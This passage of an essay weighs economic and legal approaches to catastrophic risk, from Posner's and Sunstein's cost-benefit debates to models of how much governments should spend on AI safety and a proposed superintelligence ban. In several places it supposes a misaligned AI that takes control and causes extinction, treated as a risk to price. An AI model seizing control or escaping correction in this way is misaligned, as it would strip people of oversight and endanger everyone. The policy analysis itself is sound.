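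Sunstein's argument also rests on the distinction between risk, where officials can assign probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they know the possible outcomes but not the odds. Under uncertainty, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. He was less favorable to this idea in 2003, when he warned that it would draw money toward the least understood hazards and that it might be better to gather information until the probabilities became clearer.

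Sunstein also limits the principle by considering the cost of precautions and the new dangers they create. His principle therefore differs from what the journalist Ron Suskind called the One Per Cent Doctrine, after Vice President Dick Cheney's response to reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance of this, the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response. Under that rule, a government would spend up to a hundred times the expected loss. It might close the borders to keep out a smuggled bomb, and the *City Journal* review points out that such a shutdown could kill thousands by deepening world poverty.

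With these limits, the principle comes close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It differs only in supporting paying extra to avoid the largest losses and acting without a probability estimate. The reviewer doubts that this is enough, because leaders often cannot know the real risks when they most need guidance.

Farber thinks Sunstein is heading in the right direction but that officials need a more definite method. He proposes taking a weighted average of the worst and best plausible cases. Suppose one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. An official who puts 70% of the weight on the worse model would treat the harm as $7.3 billion. The weight reflects how cautious the official wants to be and is not an estimate of probability. Farber's rule makes that choice explicit, but two officials with the same evidence can still reach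 opposite decisions.

### Whose losses count

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the strongest objection to weighing catastrophes this way in his review of *Worst-Case Scenarios* for the *London Review of Books* (2008). Sunstein measures losses largely by what people would pay to avoid them. Waldron replies that "poor people would pay less simply because they have less." Someone without $100,000 cannot pay that much to escape a 10% chance of dying of cancer. By this method, that person's life is worth less than $1 million, and a government may struggle to justify spending more than that to save it.

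The effect on catastrophe policy could be large. Suppose a rich country could prevent 1,000 deaths in a poor one by spending $1 billion to cut its emissions. At $7 million a life, the American figure that Posner cites, the benefit is $7 billion and the cuts are worthwhile. If analysts use $500,000, the most the people in danger can pay, the benefit is $500 million, and the cuts fail the cost-benefit test only because the victims are poor.

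Sunstein's defense is that governments should respect people's own judgments about how much to spend on safety. When an agency orders cleaner drinking water, the water company passes the cost on to its customers, and a poor household might reasonably prefer to spend the money on something else. This argument is fair when the same people pay for a precaution and benefit from it, but it fails for climate change, where people in one country cause much of the harm that people in another suffer.

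Sunstein concedes much of this. He suggests that greenhouse gas emissions might count as a kind of tort, a wrong for which emitters should pay damages, and he accepts that Americans may have a special obligation to reduce the harm. Waldron complains that Sunstein then returns to calculations that leave these matters out, as when he defends at length the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol by counting only costs and benefits to Americans.

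A government could answer part of the objection by valuing every life equally, whatever the person's income or country. That would still leave out corrective justice, the duty to repair the harm one has caused, because a cost-benefit total does not depend on who caused the harm. Sunstein has proposed that rich countries pay poor ones to cut emissions or prepare for warming. Such payments could meet much of the obligation if they came early enough, but compensation cannot reach people the catastrophe has already killed.

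### Where Sunstein and Posner part

Waldron's objection applies to Posner too, since Posner, like Sunstein, starts from what people pay to reduce their risks. Posner and Sunstein also agree that people neglect some improbable disasters, that officials should compare the costs and benefits of precautions, and that a catastrophe may justify more caution than its expected cost alone would.

Posner and Sunstein differ most when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. Posner prefers to guess it, as he did for the Brookhaven collider, or to work backward from current spending to the probability it implies. Sunstein is more willing to do without a probability and guard against the worst case, if the precautions are affordable. His principle for irreversible harm could support a pause at Brookhaven while neutral experts studied the danger, if the pause cost little and the study was likely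 to teach them something. Deciding how much to spend on the pause would still require a guess at the probability.

Posner worries mainly that people neglect catastrophic risks, and he gives less attention to the harm that precautions can do. Sunstein would count that harm from the start, including the loss of liberty that Posner left out of his bioterrorism calculation. But Sunstein gives no general rule for how much extra a government should pay to avoid a catastrophe, so an official with a fixed budget would still need numbers like those Posner tried to supply.

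## What the two approaches say about catastrophe from AI

Sunstein later returned to the official who cannot assign probabilities in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024), which uses artificial intelligence as one of its main examples. Knightian uncertainty is pure when an official knows nothing about the odds, and bounded when she knows only a range, such as a chance of catastrophe between 1% and 10%. He asks whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

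When the uncertainty is bounded, it may be enough to use break-even analysis, which finds how large or how likely a benefit must be for a policy to be worth its cost. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth adopting even at the low end of that range. By the same reasoning, if some use of AI costs society $500 million and brings at least $600 million in benefits, a ban would be a mistake. The method fails when the ranges of costs and benefits overlap, for example when a technology's harms and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more.

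### When to guard against the worst case

For those harder cases, Sunstein returns to maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst case is least bad. He uses a 2006 example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks wiser.

Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the risky option's worst outcome. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met these conditions, though Sunstein remarks that the crops now look like a dated example.

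Sunstein weighs four objections, starting with the weakest:

1. *Maximin is trivial.* Anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein agrees that the easy cases are easy, and says that real precautions usually cost a great deal.
2. *It requires infinite aversion to risk.* Economists complained that maximin rejects even a gamble with excellent odds. Sunstein replies that under pure uncertainty there are no odds to ignore. He concedes that the objection has some force under bounded uncertainty, for example when the chance of disaster is known to be below 0.05%.
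3. *Uncertainty does not exist.* The economist Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and nobody would take those choices as evidence of how dangerous cars are.
4. *Pure uncertainty is rare.* He largely accepts this, since regulators can often find at least a range. But he thinks that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them.

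His own advice is to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society gives up by avoiding it. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million, maximin would require banning it, which is hard to defend. A society that paid to remove every possible catastrophe of unknown probability might also have nothing left to prevent a very bad harm with a 90% chance of happening.

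Applying the tests to AI, Sunstein concludes that eliminating the risk of AI's worst cases would forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Yet he finds strong protective measures reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary, where the probability of real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. These conclusions are consistent as long as the measures stop well short of eliminating the risk. Testing a powerful system before its release means losing a small part of AI's benefits, whereas halting development could lose most of them. Sunstein leaves decisions about measures between those extremes to judgment.

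### Putting a price on the risk

Economists and philosophers working in Posner's tradition have tried to be more definite. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite him as a precedent, but they use the ordinary value of a statistical life and count only American lives. They consider a ten-year American program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. It includes measures such as vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens and work on AI safety.

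Their calculation has four steps:

1. The program lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
2. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. Applied to 330 million Americans, the reduction saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
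4. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The program therefore passes. The table changes one input at a time to find which of them matters most.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| $11.8 million a life | $1.09 trillion | $2.70 |
| 3% discount rate | $945 billion | $2.40 |
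| Risk falls by 0.05 points | $323 billion | $0.80 |
| Risk falls by 0.01 points | $65 billion | $0.16 |
| $50,000 a life, Posner's value for extinction | $4.6 billion | $0.01 |

The program would fail a cost-benefit test at Posner's value of $50,000 per life, but few people now defend that figure. The values that American agencies use differ by less than a factor of three, whereas the estimated reduction in risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The program fails if that reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, but they give little support for even the lower figure. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence and to agree that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which mostly restates the claim.

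The case for the AI part of the program is stronger because that part is cheap. They put its cost at no more than $10 billion for the decade. The same arithmetic implies that its benefits would match its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. They draw on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, or about 1% a decade. If he is right, the work needs to remove only about 0.15% of the risk. If the true risk is a hundred times smaller, it needs to remove 15%, which is much harder.

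Posner's inverse method also suggests that governments neglect the risk from AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Dividing that by Posner's $600 trillion for extinction gives an implied probability of 1 in 12 million a year, while Ord's estimate is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Even if spending has since risen a hundredfold, Ord's estimate is still more than 100 times the implied probability. As with asteroids, this gap is a strong clue that governments spend too little, but it can't be used to work out how much they should spend.

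Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does try to say how much. Jones is an economist at Stanford, and he starts from a value of $10 million a life. To avoid a 1% chance of death, a person would pay $100,000, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. But that is the price of removing the whole risk, and safety spending may remove little of it. He therefore multiplies three numbers:

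*spending on safety ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. It corresponds to *a* in Parson's correction of Posner. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the answer is 1.8%.

Jones's full model justifies more spending. It assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, half of which no amount of money can remove, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. When Jones varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, even though he gave no weight to future generations. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

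In a third of the simulations, though, the right amount was zero, because the risk was small or the money did little good. Jones would spend nothing if the risk were 0.1% and his other main assumptions were unchanged. Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, and it may work much less well at the scale he considers. One percent of American GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley could think of only $10 billion of AI work for a decade.

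Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI, while Growiec and Prettner ask whether a planner acting for humanity should allow it. In their model, AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but may kill everyone at once. The highest risk worth accepting depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which in their model also measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%.

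The reason is how the model scores well-being. At a risk aversion of 2, the score for a year of life is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, and the results imply that *c* starts at about 47,000, presumably in dollars. A person at that level already has 99.998% of the well-being that any amount of money could bring, so growth can add almost nothing to make up for the risk. At a risk aversion of 1, well-being rises without limit as people get richer. The model's answer therefore depends mostly on a formula that nobody can test at such levels of wealth. The main calculation also leaves out lives saved by AI, and Jones reports that in his earlier work fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality.

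The case for paying to make AI safer depends less on the choice of risk aversion. Even with a risk aversion of 1, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. No government could collect that much, but a far lower figure could still justify spending more than the world does now.

### What American agencies do with such risks

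Few of these calculations have come from regulators. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public regulatory assessment that tried to put a value on controls on misaligned AI. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances, in effect a *de minimis* rule. Phillips-Robins proposed that agencies not ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

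Phillips-Robins also wanted to add catastrophic risk to Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis. Agencies would calculate costs and benefits first, then make an argument in words that could persuade someone who distrusted the numbers. He worried that a tiny, uncertain probability multiplied by an enormous loss could otherwise justify almost anything. Requiring that argument is a sensible safeguard against calculations like Posner's for the Brookhaven collider.

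Better guidance might change little, however. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, pointed out that the White House reviews the rules agencies propose but hardly ever reviews their decisions to propose nothing. Cost-benefit analysis therefore rarely prompts useful rules, though it can stop wasteful ones. He thinks inaction is usually the greater danger with catastrophic risks. He proposed that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs search across the government for worthwhile measures that nobody had taken up. When Sunstein ran the office, it did something similar by telling agencies to look for existing rules that needed revision.

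The budget office revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version set a default discount rate of 2% and recommended counting effects on the whole world. *Guidance Is Not Enough* reports that the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. Kenkel, who had criticized parts of the revision, notes that the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%, is back in force. The choice of rate makes a modest difference for a disaster within ten years, but preventing a dollar of harm a century from now is worth 14 cents today at 2% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%.

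A second change, which may matter more, is a January 2025 executive order that tells agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to save more from the repeals than the new rule costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces the cost-benefit test, although the older order that requires the test still stands. An AI safety rule that cost $1 billion would need more than $1 billion in savings from repealing other rules, whether it prevented $2 billion of expected harm or $2 trillion. Research grants are not rules, so much of what Shulman and Thornley recommend could go ahead anyway.

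### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency and no accepted theory from which to derive one. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of her skill with rare and unprecedented events. Some of the evidence supports them. Shulman and Thornley, who rely on such estimates, admit that AI researchers' answers in one survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded.

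Phillips-Robins had already given what is probably the best reply, which is that an official who does nothing about AI is also making a bet, one she would not make if she thought disaster likely. She also cannot avoid numbers by guarding only against "realistic" threats, as Gardiner suggested, because she must still decide how likely a threat has to be to count as realistic. The right response to bad estimates is therefore to improve them.

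This shows that officials must act as if they had a probability. It does not make a guess of 10% any better than a guess of 1%, as Sunstein argued with his example of the Labradors. A $10 billion research program may be worthwhile at either figure, so the exact number hardly matters there. It matters more in deciding whether to build the technology at all, since 5% is far above one of Growiec and Prettner's limits and far below another.

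The estimates also cast doubt on treating AI as a low-probability risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Ord's 10% over a century averages about 0.1% a year, which is about 250 times the annual risk that Posner used for asteroids and some 10,000 times the risk he assumed for the collider. Calling AI a low-probability risk therefore takes a side in a dispute about how likely catastrophe is. Anyone who believes the higher figures needs no special principle for remote catastrophes, because ordinary expected cost already makes the risk a priority. Posner's problem of how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous loss remains for those who think the true chance is one in a million.

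### Testing precaution on a ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The best argument for a ban is that the harm it guards against is irreversible. Growiec and Prettner expect that people could not correct a misaligned AI once it took control. Extinction would be permanent, whereas Congress can repeal a ban if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Under Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions, the planner should refuse any risk above 0.28%, and the median researcher in Jones's survey puts the risk many times higher.

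But a ban also has worst cases. People may die of diseases that advanced AI would have cured, or in a pandemic it would have helped to stop. If other countries keep developing AI, the first superintelligent system may come from developers who take less care. These harms are speculative, but so is an AI takeover, and Sunstein argued against the strong precautionary principle on the grounds that speculative harms count on both sides.

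Maximin does not settle the matter, because AI meets only some of Gardiner's conditions. The worst outcome is unacceptable and the probabilities are arguably unreliable, but nearly everyone cares about the benefits AI could bring. That last condition would be met if a ban gave up only a small part of those benefits. The magazine *Reason* objected that the proposed ban would criminalize today's AI, in which case Americans would lose benefits they already have. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

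A temporary pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban under Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm, because it keeps both options open. Its value depends on what researchers could learn about controlling such systems during the pause, and on whether other countries paused too. If American researchers solved nothing in a year and foreign developers caught up, everyone would face the same risk with less time to deal with it.
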